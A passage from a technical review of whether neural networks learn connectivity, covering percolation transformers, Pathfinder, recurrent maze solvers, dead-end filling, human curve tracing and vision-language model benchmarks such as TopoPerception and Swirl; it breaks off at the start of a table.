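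This is an advantage for the study, which aimed to recover the topology of images too large to analyse directly. On connectivity, the study shows that convolutional networks can count familiar objects. Hannouch and Chalup acknowledge that this line of work has not yet covered blocks in several pieces, linked cavities or cavities bent into new shapes. Bent cavities would be a good test because bending leaves the Betti numbers unchanged, so a sharp fall in accuracy would mean the network had been recognising shapes.

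### Transformers on percolation

The correlator transformer, from *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data*, classified 99.3% of its percolation images correctly. Half of these images were shuffled versions of the others, so a count of neighbouring pixels could have separated them. The network's first layer combines pixel values only by multiplying them in pairs, its second layer multiplies three at a time, and so on. This design let the researchers measure which products the classification depended on, and they found that pairs were crucial.

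A weighted sum of pair products, compared with a threshold, is a perceptron of order 2 in Minsky and Papert's sense. No such perceptron can detect top-to-bottom paths in general, even in a 16 by 16 image. This follows from Minsky and Papert's striped drawings, which have such a path exactly when they are connected. If the network relied on pairs alone, its score depended on how the researchers made the disconnected images.

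The researchers argue that an earlier network for the same kind of data can't detect global structure efficiently because it is convolutional. But they don't report how any convolutional network scored on the percolation images, and such a network could count neighbouring pairs just as well.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate percolating grids rather than classify them. They trained it only on 16 by 16 grids in which a cluster of filled cells runs from the bottom row to the top. The transformer goes through the cells row by row from the bottom and predicts whether each one is filled, using the cells before it.

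Hitchcock and colleagues tested the network by removing the top eight rows from 16,384 grids and having it fill them in. They then measured the height of the tallest cluster, which is 16 if the completed grid percolates. Networks trained mostly on sparse grids learned to build tall clusters faster than networks trained mostly on dense ones.

The explanation resembles the one for broken vessels. In most grids, the majority of cells don't affect whether a cluster reaches the top, and predictions for these cells dominate the loss throughout training. Hitchcock and colleagues call a cell critical if, given the cells before it, the grid can percolate only if that cell is filled. Their analysis indicates that better predictions at critical cells reduce the loss more when the grid is sparse, which makes sense because a cluster in a sparse grid has fewer alternative routes to the top.

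To complete a grid well, the network has to continue a cluster that already reaches the bottom, so the test involves connectivity. But a network that filled too many cells would also produce tall clusters, so cluster height needs to be interpreted together with density. The study has no convolutional network for comparison and is more informative about the choice of training data than about architecture.

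### Pathfinder as a sequence of pixels

Pathfinder has a longer record of results from different architectures on the same task. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, November 2020) turned it into a test for transformers that read sequences. The pixels of each 32 by 32 image are listed row by row, giving a sequence of 1,024 numbers. A harder version, Path-X, uses 128 by 128 images, giving 16,384 numbers.

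Listing the pixels this way removes the two-dimensional layout of the image. A pixel and the one directly below it are 32 positions apart in the short sequence and 128 apart in the long one, so the network has to learn from the data that they are neighbours. A convolutional network that receives the image has these neighbour relations built in.

Eleven kinds of transformer scored between 66.6% and 77.1% on the short version of Pathfinder, and none did better than chance on Path-X, the longer version. Tay and colleagues trained all of them from random weights with largely fixed settings, and warned that tuning could change the ranking.

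State-space models later did much better. A state-space model reads the sequence one number at a time and keeps a running summary x, which it updates with each new input u:

$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n, \qquad y_n = C x_n$$

Each output y is then a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, with weight CAᵏB on the input from k steps earlier. The weights are the same at every position, so the layer is a convolution with a kernel as long as the sequence. A determines how far back the layer can reach. If x is a single number and A is 0.9, an input from 1,000 steps earlier has a relative weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶, too small to affect the output. If A is 0.999, the relative weight is 0.37. S4, a state-space model from 2022, starts training with weights that fade slowly, and scored 94.2% on Pathfinder and 96.4% on Path-X.

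The network that succeeded where the transformers had failed was built from convolutions, but its kernels were thousands of pixels long, while those in most image networks are 3 by 3. The result is evidence that convolution itself isn't the cause, though small kernels still could be.

Much of the transformers' failure turned out to come from how they were trained. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) added a stage before the usual training, called self-pretraining, which trains the network only on the task's own images, without labels. In one version, they hid half of the pixels and trained the network to fill them in. Self-pretraining uses no extra data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

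| Network | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, same size as in 2020 | 71.4 | Chance |
| The same with self-pretraining | 88.5 | 87.7 |
| Larger transformer | 76.6 | 84.7 |
| The same with self-pretraining | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| S4 | 94.2 | 96.4 |
| The same with self-pretraining | 94.9 | 96.9 |

With self-pretraining, S4's lead over the larger transformer fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8 on Pathfinder, and from 11.6 to 4 on Path-X. Amos and colleagues report that self-pretraining still gave significant gains when models trained with and without it used the same amount of computation, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. Most of the apparent gap between the architectures came from how well the usual training worked for each.

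Self-pretraining also helped S4 once the images were large enough, raising its accuracy from 67.8% to 87.1% on a version with 256 by 256 pixels. Pretraining on ordinary text was less useful. A language model with 70 million parameters reached 80.1% on Pathfinder after text pretraining, compared with 74.3% when it started from random weights.

The gains may come from the many small targets that hidden pixels give the network in each image, instead of a single yes or no. Filling in a missing dash requires predicting how a path continues, which is a useful step towards following the path. This would fit Lotfi and colleagues' finding that drawing the solution helps. But self-pretraining also produced large gains on a task with nested lists of random numbers, where the hidden numbers can rarely be inferred from the others, so it must also help in some more general way, perhaps by giving the network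 better starting weights.

All these scores are for one label per image, on test images from the same generator as the training images. The dashes in Pathfinder never touch. The results show that the effects of architecture and training are easy to confuse, but they don't show that any of these networks would pass a test of connected components.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Some evidence suggests that architecture matters for networks that predict a value at every pixel. In *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design*, Courtois (2022) trained U-Net to estimate depth in synthetic images of rectangles. Other researchers had suspected that U-Net makes poor use of its large receptive field, and adding layers that connect distant positions did improve its performance. In the original Pathfinder study, however, a similar addition made no discernible difference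 to image classifiers, and U-Net succeeded without one.

*Computational origins of shape perception* makes a cleaner comparison, although it tests shape recognition, not connectivity. Its convolutional networks and transformers had the same learning objective and differed only in architecture. The transformers needed varied views of an object to learn its shape, while the convolutional networks learned it in nearly every condition, including those with little variety. A comparison of connectivity should therefore include several dataset sizes, because a single size could favour convolution just because the dataset is small.

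The fairest experiment would keep one segmentation network and change only the operation that combines positions. One version would use 3 by 3 convolutions. Another would use attention, the operation in transformers that weighs positions by their content, restricted to 3 by 3 windows. A third would use convolutions with very long kernels, and a fourth would use attention across the whole image. The four versions would match as closely as possible in depth, pooling and number of parameters.

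Every version would train on the same images and receive the same starting pixel, with a label at each pixel for whether it is connected to the start. The images would come in the pairs described earlier, which differ only in where a gap is. Each version would get the same total computation and the same number of training runs with different settings. Matching the number of runs matters because ResNet-50's success on Pathfinder came from the best of 20 runs. Half of the runs would include self-pretraining.

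The test images would come from families of shapes not used to train any of the networks, and some would contain longer paths than any training image. For example, researchers could train the networks on winding lines and tree-shaped mazes, then test them on spirals.

If convolution itself is the cause, the version with 3 by 3 attention should beat the one with 3 by 3 convolutions. If the small window is the cause, both 3 by 3 versions should fail on long paths while the two long-range versions succeed. If self-pretraining closes most of the gaps, as it did on Pathfinder, that would suggest training is the cause. And if every version did well on new mazes but failed on spirals, these changes to the architecture would not be enough to make a network learn connectivity.

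## Whether recurrent networks that solve mazes have learned connectivity

A network that replaces convolution with attention still has a fixed number of layers. Recurrence, the remedy researchers propose most often, removes that limit. The best evidence for it comes from recurrent convolutional networks that train on small mazes with pixel labels and then solve mazes about 500 times larger in area. These networks clearly learn something they can repeat, but it may work only on the kind of maze they trained on.

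### From 9 by 9 to 201 by 201

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) trained segmentation networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares. Each maze has exactly one route between any two open squares. The input is a colour image with black walls, a red start and a green goal. The label is a mask with a 1 at every pixel on the path and a 0 elsewhere, and the loss is cross-entropy over the pixels. Accuracy is the fraction of mazes for which the whole mask is right.

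The recurrent network repeats a block of four convolutional layers, while the feedforward version has the same layers but separate weights for each block. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with 44 layers in each network, the recurrent version solved 29.7% and the feedforward version 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half of these larger mazes, and over 70% when they ran for five more repetitions.

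Running a maze-solving recurrent network for much longer made its answers worse. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. One of their two ways to prevent it is to give the recurrent block the original maze as well as its own previous output at every repetition, so information about the walls isn't lost.

The other change is to train over a random number of repetitions. The training program draws two random numbers, n and k, that add up to at most 30. The network runs for n repetitions without learning from them, then for k more, and the loss compares the result with the correct path. Because the network has no count of the repetitions that have passed, it has to learn a step that improves any partial answer. This comparison makes up only 1% of the total loss for mazes, and the rest comes from a normal run of 30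 repetitions.

With both the random steps and the repeated input, networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes. Without the random steps they solved 83%, and without the repeated input they failed. Given 2,000 iterations, the equivalent of 10,004 convolutional layers, the networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. The corridors are two pixels wide, so one missing pixel doesn't cut the path.

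Bansal and colleagues also erased the network's internal features after 50 repetitions, and the network solved the maze again. When they instead replaced the features with those from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. The network therefore keeps using the input image rather than just preserving an earlier answer.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a network with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 784,000 for the network of Bansal and colleagues. It solved every 201 by 201 maze in the test. The network is a neural cellular automaton, in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same small learned rule to its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. In this version, a random share of the cells skips each step. During training, the network often started from its own earlier states, to which the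 researchers had added noise and damage.

| Network | Training mazes | Test mazes | Steps at test time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 9 by 9 | 13 by 13 | 25 | Over 70% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 9 by 9 | 201 by 201 | 2,000 | 74% |
| Etcheverry and colleagues | 9 by 9 | 201 by 201 | 13,000 | 100% |

The automaton sees only its immediate neighbours at each step, so small kernels are no obstacle when a network can run for long enough.

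### Answers that fade

Extra steps help a network only if it retains the results of earlier ones. Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, turned Pathfinder into a segmentation task in which the network labels the dashed path that starts at a white dot. They trained the hGRU, which had solved the original version, where each image needs only one label. Standard training stores every step in memory, which limited them to six steps.

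On paths of 14 dashes, the network reached an intersection over union (the number of pixels shared by the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either) of 0.98. When the network ran for 40 steps instead of six, its segmentation deteriorated severely. The loss had scored only the sixth step, so training did not require the network to preserve the answer afterwards.

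The remedy is to make each step contractive. If F is one step of the network, x the image, and h₁ and h₂ two possible internal states, then F is contractive if

$$\lVert F(x, h_1) - F(x, h_2) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert$$

for some λ below 1. With λ = 0.9, any two states are less than half as far apart after seven steps, and after 40 steps less than 1.5% of the original distance remains. Whatever state the network starts in, it approaches the same final state for a given image and then stays there.

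Activation functions that squash their output into a narrow range make a network more stable but tend to limit what it can learn. A convolutional LSTM with such functions reached only 0.81 on the same task. Linsley and colleagues therefore kept the hGRU's activation functions unchanged and added a penalty to the loss when a step near the final state didn't shrink differences enough. The hGRU still scored 0.98, and its segmentation was now still intact after 40 steps.

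A stable final state also allows the gradient to be calculated from that state alone, so the memory needed for training no longer grows with the number of steps. Networks trained this way for 80 steps scored above 0.90 on paths of 14, 20 and 25 dashes. A version with 3 by 3 kernels and 300 steps did nearly as well on the 14-dash paths as the original with 15 by 15 kernels. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) builds a similar limit into maze networks and reports that much smaller models can then solve the same problems.

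A network can also keep the right answer while its internal state keeps changing. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, ran the network released by Bansal and colleagues for 3,400 steps. On 95 of 100 mazes of 29 by 29 squares, its internal state ended up alternating between two values, while the mask it produced stayed correct. Another network always settled at a single state but made more mistakes on the largest mazes, so settling does not guarantee a correct answer.

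### Choosing when to stop

*Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a recurrent network that learns when to stop, instead of having its number of steps set by hand. At each step the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops when the scores add up to almost 1. It computes its output from an average of its internal states, weighted by these scores. An extra term in the loss rewards stopping early.

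The networks were trained on Pathfinder images with paths of 9, 14 and 18 dashes, and on mazes of 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 squares, then tested on harder images. Pathfinder has one label per image, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, while the mazes have a label for each pixel and guessing gives 0%.

| Network | 21 dashes | 24 dashes | 19 by 19 mazes | 25 by 25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocRNN, learned stopping | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
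| ConvGRU, learned stopping | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| hGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |
| Feedforward ResNet | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

Veerabadran and colleagues designed LocRNN, modelling it on connections within the visual cortex. Both networks with learned stopping took more steps on longer paths, including paths longer than any in training. Stopping when the state settles did worse. The researchers suggest one reason is that the output is already stable in the first few steps on a maze, because the network labels every pixel as "not path".

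Even so, LocRNN solved only half of the 25 by 25 mazes, whereas the networks of Bansal and colleagues solved nearly all 59 by 59 mazes by running for a large fixed number of steps. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently, but learned stopping evidently isn't necessary for solving larger mazes. Its main benefit is saving computation on easy mazes.

Stopping each pixel separately would save more computation, but it can fail because a pixel's label can be right before its internal state is ready for its neighbours to use. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a released maze network that had been trained to avoid overthinking. It never lost a solved maze when it ran for longer. But when they froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its correct answer appeared, the network solved none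 of 32 mazes. It solved all of them when they waited four more repetitions before freezing.

Etcheverry and colleagues lowered a confident cell's chance of updating at each step from 0.8 to 0.4. On 201 by 201 mazes, this cut the total number of cell updates by about 30%, although the network needed more steps.

### Filling in dead ends

The Alignment Forum post *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent convolutional network that seems to use dead-end filling, a simple rule that can solve large mazes without loops. At each step, the network discards every open square that has only one open neighbour left, except for the start and the goal.

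In the maze below, `#` is an open square, `.` is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal. The second drawing shows the round in which the rule removes each square.

```
maze         after filling
S # # # #    S # # 2 1
. . # . .    . . # . .
# # # # G    5 6 # # G
# . . . .    4 . . . .
# # # . .    3 2 1 . .
```

The first round removes the tips of the two side branches. The squares next to them become dead ends, and the second round removes those. The shorter branch is now gone, and the longer one takes six rounds. A square on the path always has two neighbours on the path, so the rule never removes it. The remaining squares form the mask that the network has to produce.

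The rule only has to count each square's open neighbours and never follows the path from S to G, so a 3 by 3 window is enough. The same rule works on mazes of any size if it runs for long enough.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Hoover, Blayney and Whittington, 2026) shows that a model can learn to solve mazes with only 18 trainable parameters. The model assigns an energy to every possible mask and changes one square at a time to lower that energy. After 0.13 seconds of training on one graphics processor, it solved every test maze in a set of 30 by 30 mazes that each have a single solution. The seven recurrent networks in the comparison had up to 27 million parameters and average accuracies between 40% and 99%.

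The learned weights amount to dead-end filling. An energy can do this if, for example, each square in the mask adds 1.5 to it and each pair of neighbouring squares in the mask subtracts 1. All open squares start in the mask. Removing a square with one neighbour in the mask changes the energy by −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the square is removed. Removing a square with two such neighbours changes it by −1.5 + 2 = +0.5, so the square stays.

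Hoover and colleagues warn against using such easily solved mazes to judge whether recurrent methods will scale to harder reasoning. In tests of connectivity, a perfect score on loop-free mazes doesn't show whether the network finds paths or removes dead ends.

### What one loop does

If we open one more square in the drawing, below the middle of the third row, the longer branch joins up with itself:

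```
maze         after filling
S # # # #    S # # 2 1
. . # . .    . . # . .
# # # # G    # # # # G
# . # . .    # . # . .
# # # . .    # # # . .
```

The path from S to G is the same as before, and it is still the only one that doesn't visit a square twice. Flood fill from S still reaches G in six steps. But every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours, so none of them becomes a dead end, and the rule leaves seven extra squares in the mask however long it runs. The mask also stops changing after two rounds instead of six, so a network that stops when its output settles would stop sooner on the maze it gets wrong.

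Knutson and colleagues found this kind of error in the network that Bansal and colleagues released. With enough steps, the network solved every maze up to 99 by 99 squares that, like its training mazes, had no loops and only one open neighbour at the start. When Knutson and colleagues removed walls at random to create loops, the network's accuracy fell steeply, and running it for more than 30 steps didn't help. The loops stayed in its output, as they do in dead-end filling.

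They then ran a dead-end filling program on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The network's output matched the program's on 98.8% of them, including mazes where the program was wrong. These shared errors are much better evidence about the network's rule than its perfect score on the loop-free mazes.

The network stopped matching dead-end filling when the start could have more than one open neighbour. Its accuracy on loop-free 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling solves these mazes without error. The more open neighbours the start had, the more often the network failed. Some of its masks were one or two pixels off, and others lacked long stretches of the path. The network evidently learned something close to dead-end filling that also relies on where the training mazes begin.

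### Training on mazes with loops

Knutson and colleagues tried adding loops to the training data by retraining networks on 9 by 9 mazes in which each wall had a small chance of being opened. A 1% chance greatly improved overall test accuracy. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the networks' outputs no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

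Loops also require a more complicated rule. One way to find the shortest path is to record each square's distance from S and from G. In the drawing with the loop, the shortest path has six steps, and the two distances add up to 6 for every square on it. The loop square just left of the path has distances of 5 and 3, which add up to 8, so it doesn't belong in the mask. Another way is to let a wave spread from S, record at each square which neighbour the wave came from, and follow these directions back from G. Both methods store more at each square than whether it is still in the mask.

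Recurrent networks can learn to handle loops with suitable training data and design. The Maze-Hard dataset has 1,000 training mazes of 30 by 30 squares, whose solutions are at least 110 steps long and often not unique. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a cellular automaton on these mazes, using shortest paths from a breadth-first search as labels, and it scored 94.7% in a single run. In one example, it settled on a valid path, then a shorter one, and finally the shortest. Hoover and colleagues solved nearly all of Maze-Hard after adding hidden variables to their model.

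Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, also use these mazes. Their automaton can select which positions to read at each step, so information can reach a cell from far away without passing through every cell in between. They report that it finds shortest paths better than earlier recurrent models.

These results show that a recurrent network can handle loops, but the networks were trained and tested on mazes of the same size. The networks that solved mazes hundreds of times larger had trained on mazes without loops. Knutson and colleagues' attempt to train one network to handle both loops and larger mazes suggests that combining the two abilities may be difficult.

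Mazes also remain hard for some recurrent models that don't label pixels. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) tests a model that processes a 39 by 39 maze for 50 internal steps and then lists the moves from start to goal. The model got 96.3% of the individual moves right but only 61.6% of the complete routes, compared with 37.4% of complete routes for an earlier model.

### Mazes without a solution

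Every pixel-labelled maze in these experiments has a path from start to goal, so the networks had to find the path but never had to decide whether one exists. A network that had learned path existence should also recognise when a wall cuts the goal off from the start.

Dead-end filling would partly pass that test. It never joins two separate components or cuts the start (S) off from the goal (G). In a maze without loops, if no path exists, it removes everything except S and G, so checking whether S still has a neighbour in the mask shows whether there is a path.

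That check fails in mazes with loops. If S leads to a loop and G lies in a separate component, S still has a neighbour in the mask after the filling stops. S and G are connected in the mask exactly when they are connected in the maze, but determining whether they are connected requires tracing a path through the remaining cells.

Recurrence gives a network enough steps to do that tracing, and the contractive penalty helps it keep the result, but neither makes it learn to trace. Flood fill and dead-end filling both repeat the same step over a small window, so a recurrent network can carry out either one, and the training images determine which it learns. On the loop-free mazes, dead-end filling worked as well as a method that also handles loops, and it was simpler to learn. Training also affected what Villalobos and colleagues' recurrent network learned about curves. It learned to spread a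 label but not to stop at the curve until they changed how they trained it.

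## What the results say about spatial understanding in people and current models

A recurrent network can solve mazes of 201 by 201 squares and still fail on a small one that contains a loop. Whether failures like this show that neural networks don't understand space depends on what counts as understanding and on how well people do on the same kinds of task.

### Three tests of behaviour

For connectivity, three tests make the dispute concrete:

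- The system gives right answers on families of shapes that it has never seen.
- Its answer stays the same when someone bends or stretches a drawing without making or breaking a connection.
- Its answer changes when a single pixel makes or breaks the connection in question.

The last two tests pull in opposite directions, as these drawings show:

```
original     deformed     cut
.......      .......      .......
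A#####B      A##.##B      A##.##B
.......      ..###..      ..#.#..
.......      .......      .......
```

A path joins A to B in both the original and the deformed drawing, which differ in four pixels. Changing just one pixel of the deformed drawing gives the cut drawing, which has no path. A system that judges by overall similarity therefore groups the deformed drawing with the cut one instead of the original.

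Each test detects failures that the others miss. A network that always answers "connected" passes the deformation test. The percolation network of Bayo and colleagues failed even an easier version of the one-pixel test, since a complete firebreak hardly changed its answers. Dead-end filling handles bends and cuts correctly in mazes without loops, so its failure appears only when it is tested on an unfamiliar kind of maze.

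The three tests cover one spatial relation. A flood-fill program passes them all but can't judge distance or recognise a rotated object, so passing them doesn't show a general understanding of space.

### Two readings of a failure

One interpretation is that a network that fails these tests has only matched patterns that correlated with connectivity in its training images. The insideness networks fit this interpretation well. After training on spirals, the feedforward ones failed on nearly all of the much simpler Polar curves. A shortage of steps can't explain this failure, because the networks had already learned harder curves.

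On the opposing reading, a system's failure counts against its understanding only if it persists when the system has the kind of help a person could use. Someone who can't tell at a glance whether a path joins two points in a maze still understands what a path is, and can find the answer with more time or a pencil to mark the dead ends.

Varying the number of processing steps could distinguish the two readings. If a system only matches patterns, extra steps should barely improve its accuracy on unfamiliar shapes. If it needs time, accuracy should rise with the number of steps, and longer paths should need more of them. Feedforward networks can't be tested this way because their number of steps is fixed, but recurrent networks and models that reason in text before answering can.

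### How people trace curves

In *Visual Routines* (1984), Shimon Ullman proposed that people judge many spatial relations by running short sequences of basic operations on an image. One operation follows a curve. Another, which he called colouring, spreads activity outwards from a point until it meets a boundary, much as flood fill does. He also considered counting crossings along a ray, the method that Villalobos and colleagues built into a feedforward network, but judged it too limited to explain what people can do.

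If people trace curves step by step, longer curves should take longer. In *Curve Tracing*, Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay (1986) asked people whether two marks lay on the same curve. Response times grew with the length of curve between the marks, even when the straight-line distance stayed the same. The average tracing speed was about 40 degrees of visual angle per second, so tracing a line across a desktop monitor would take roughly a second.

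Houtkamp, Spekreijse and Roelfsema (2003) found that attention spreads gradually over a curve rather than moving along it like a spotlight. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* (Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema, 2016) extended this idea from curves to whole regions, and found that attention spread quickly through wide, open parts of an object and slowly through narrow ones. Ordinary flood fill moves one pixel per step everywhere, so the human process seems closer to a fill that takes larger steps where there is room.

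*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research as showing that longer, more cluttered or more ambiguous paths are harder for people to trace. In this respect, people resemble recurrent networks such as the hGRU, which needed more time steps for longer paths. Needing many steps therefore doesn't by itself show that a system fails to understand connectivity.

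### What people see at a glance

Lin Chen seems to claim the opposite in *Topological structure in visual perception* (1982). When Chen showed people pairs of simple figures for a few milliseconds, they could tell a solid disc from a ring more easily than from a square or a triangle, although the disc and the ring have the same round outline. Chen concluded that the visual system extracts topological properties before it works out exact shapes. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as a reason for testing vision-language models on topology.

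The findings of early sensitivity to holes and of slow, serial tracing are compatible because they concern different questions. Local counts can distinguish a disc from a ring by their Euler numbers, but they cannot show whether two marks lie on the same curve.

Doroudi concludes from Minsky and Papert's results that people should be able to learn to solve flat mazes at a glance. The reasoning is that perceptrons are very simple, so people may be able to detect anything a perceptron can without moving their eyes. The same reasoning implies that people should be able to see at a glance how many objects an image contains, even when there are many.

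Doroudi offers these as predictions, without data. The prediction about counting looks doubtful, because people can usually recognise only about four objects at a glance and must count or estimate larger numbers. But it is about what people could learn, so untrained performance doesn't settle it.

Human vision is probably not precise enough to detect a gap by counting. An unbroken line of 256 pixels contains 255 neighbouring pairs, so the number of pixels minus the number of pairs is 1. Removing one pixel from the middle leaves 255 pixels and 253 pairs, a difference of 2. A perceptron computes this difference exactly, but a visual system that only estimates large totals would miss the change. People could therefore have all the local detectors the theory requires and still not see the gap at a glance.

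### Vision-language models on 29 by 29 images

TopoPerception (Zhou et al., November 2025) tests whether vision-language models perceive the overall structure of an image. It uses the spanning-tree images described earlier, and its easiest set has 100 images from each of the three topological classes. The question and its five answer options are the same for every image, so a model can't infer the answer from the wording. Three options correspond to the classes, and the other two are always wrong. A model that guesses at random scores 20% on average if it chooses among all five options and 33.3% if it chooses among only the three classes.

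| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| o3 | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% |

None of the models scored above 33.3%. Each model chose the five options in nearly the same proportions whichever class of image it received, so its answers hardly depended on the image. This is stronger evidence of guessing than the scores are.

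Zhou and colleagues also point out that the stronger reasoning model in each family scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may distort visual information. The scores don't support this, because the ranking reflects which letters each model tended to choose. If a model's answers don't depend on the image, its accuracy is a third of the share of answers that avoid the decoys. By that calculation, o3 chose a decoy about 64% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never did.

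The result is also hard to generalise because the images are so small. A vision-language model may lose the detail of a one-pixel-wide wall before it can work out what the wall separates. The study includes no scores for people, and newer models have replaced all seven it tested.

Zhou and colleagues chose these images over mazes partly because a maze's difficulty is hard to control. Later maze tests have addressed much of this problem by setting minimum route lengths and numbers of turns.

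### Following one line past another

Hong and colleagues tested newer models on a simpler skill, following a single line. Each image in their Swirl test contains one continuous spiral with eight coloured dots on it, and the model has to list the dots in order from the start. The researchers varied how tightly the spiral was wound but kept its length, thickness and number of dots the same. Swirl is close to a deformation test because winding the line more tightly never adds or removes a connection.

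| | Loose spirals | Tight spirals |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

As the spirals got tighter, most models jumped outwards more often to a dot on the neighbouring turn and carried on from there. Doubling the image resolution did not help substantially, so the lines were not simply too close together to distinguish. The models made a similar mistake on drawings of separate wires that never cross. In between 40% and 54% of their errors on these drawings, they started correctly and then jumped to a neighbouring wire.

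Hong and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find out where the information gets lost. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity at the patch containing the current dot. The classifiers could always recover that dot's own colour, but the colour of the next dot along the line was harder to recover, and accuracy fell from 57% to 37% when two other lines ran nearby. The drop was already present in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model uses it.

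Crossings cause a different problem. *TraversalBench* (Petrova, Chen and Soljačić, 2026) tested whether models could list, in order, the markers along a single path that can cross itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the whole sequence right in 82.3% of images, GPT-5.4 in 78.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 12.8%. Accuracy held up well until just before the first crossing, then fell sharply.

Flood fill would not help at a crossing, because it would spread along every branch. The model instead has to judge which branch continues most smoothly, as in Pathfinder. The failures in *TraversalBench* are therefore weaker evidence that models struggle to find connected components than the failures on Swirl, where the line never touches itself.

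### What extra reasoning buys

Vision-language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them the extra steps that a feedforward network lacks. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) measured the effect on 100 mazes of up to 13 by 13 squares. The model had to say, without tools, whether the goal was reachable and, if so, give a shortest route. The table adds comparable results from the two line-tracing studies.

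| Task | Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GPT-5.5 | 15% | 96% |
| Mazes | GPT-5.4 | 12% | 91% |
| Mazes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 4% |
| Tight spirals | GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 75.8% |
| Hard self-crossing paths | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 47.3% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.4 Pro gave an answer for only 60% of the images, but 95% of those answers were right.

Some of the mazes in the maze test had no solution, unlike the pixel-labelled mazes in the previous section. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 wrongly claimed that a route existed in 25 of 28 unsolvable mazes. With medium reasoning, it made this mistake in 6.

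These gains support the view that the models needed time to reason. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each solved all eight of the nearly empty mazes, so they could read the grid. They failed when they had to find a way around walls.

Rodríguez Salgado nevertheless argues that a score of 96% is not evidence of human-like spatial understanding. Where their reasoning was visible, the models copied the maze into a grid of text and then searched it in words, trying one route after another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did this when the prompt told it to trace the path by eye. On ten mazes of 20 by 20 squares, GPT-5.5 got only four right, and three of those four mazes had no route. On two of the others, it ran out of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

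The argument is right that the models work differently from people, who trace on the image itself. But it also assumes that people solve a large maze in seconds without working through it step by step. Rodríguez Salgado reports no human solving times, and the curve-tracing experiments suggest that people work serially too, so both people and the models seem to take longer on longer routes.

The spiral results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 wrote almost seven times as much reasoning for tight spirals as for loose ones, even though the line wasn't any longer. People may also slow down on tight spirals, since attention spreads slowly through narrow spaces. But on tight spirals, GPT-5.4 stopped describing the line from dot to dot and tried to reconstruct the figure from its rings. Kimi K3 sorted dots by their estimated distance from the centre, which can give the right order on a spiral but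 not on a line that winds back towards the middle. These methods would therefore probably fail on unfamiliar shapes.

Claude's main problem was reading the image. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from the images and 90 when given the correct grid as text. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 6 to 80. Evidently, a model can have a workable way of deciding whether a path exists and still fail because it misreads the walls.

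### GPT-6 Astra on longer routes

*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a broader set of tests. In the maze task, the model must either list every marked point reachable from point A or name every coloured wall whose removal would connect A to B. The answer counts only if the whole list is right.

The easy mazes are 6 by 6 squares, and some of their walls leave a passage. The hard ones are 12, 18 or 24 squares wide. To make each one, Ge and colleagues removed two links from a loop-free maze, splitting it into three regions. Every connection that matters to the answer follows a winding route of at least 25, 60 or 110 moves, depending on the maze's size. Each hard maze has at least one wall whose addition or removal would change the answer.

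In a related task, sheep stand among nested fences with gaps in the outermost one. The questions include which sheep can escape and how many cannot, so the task combines insideness with path existence.

| | Mazes, easy | Mazes, hard | Sheep, easy | Sheep, hard |
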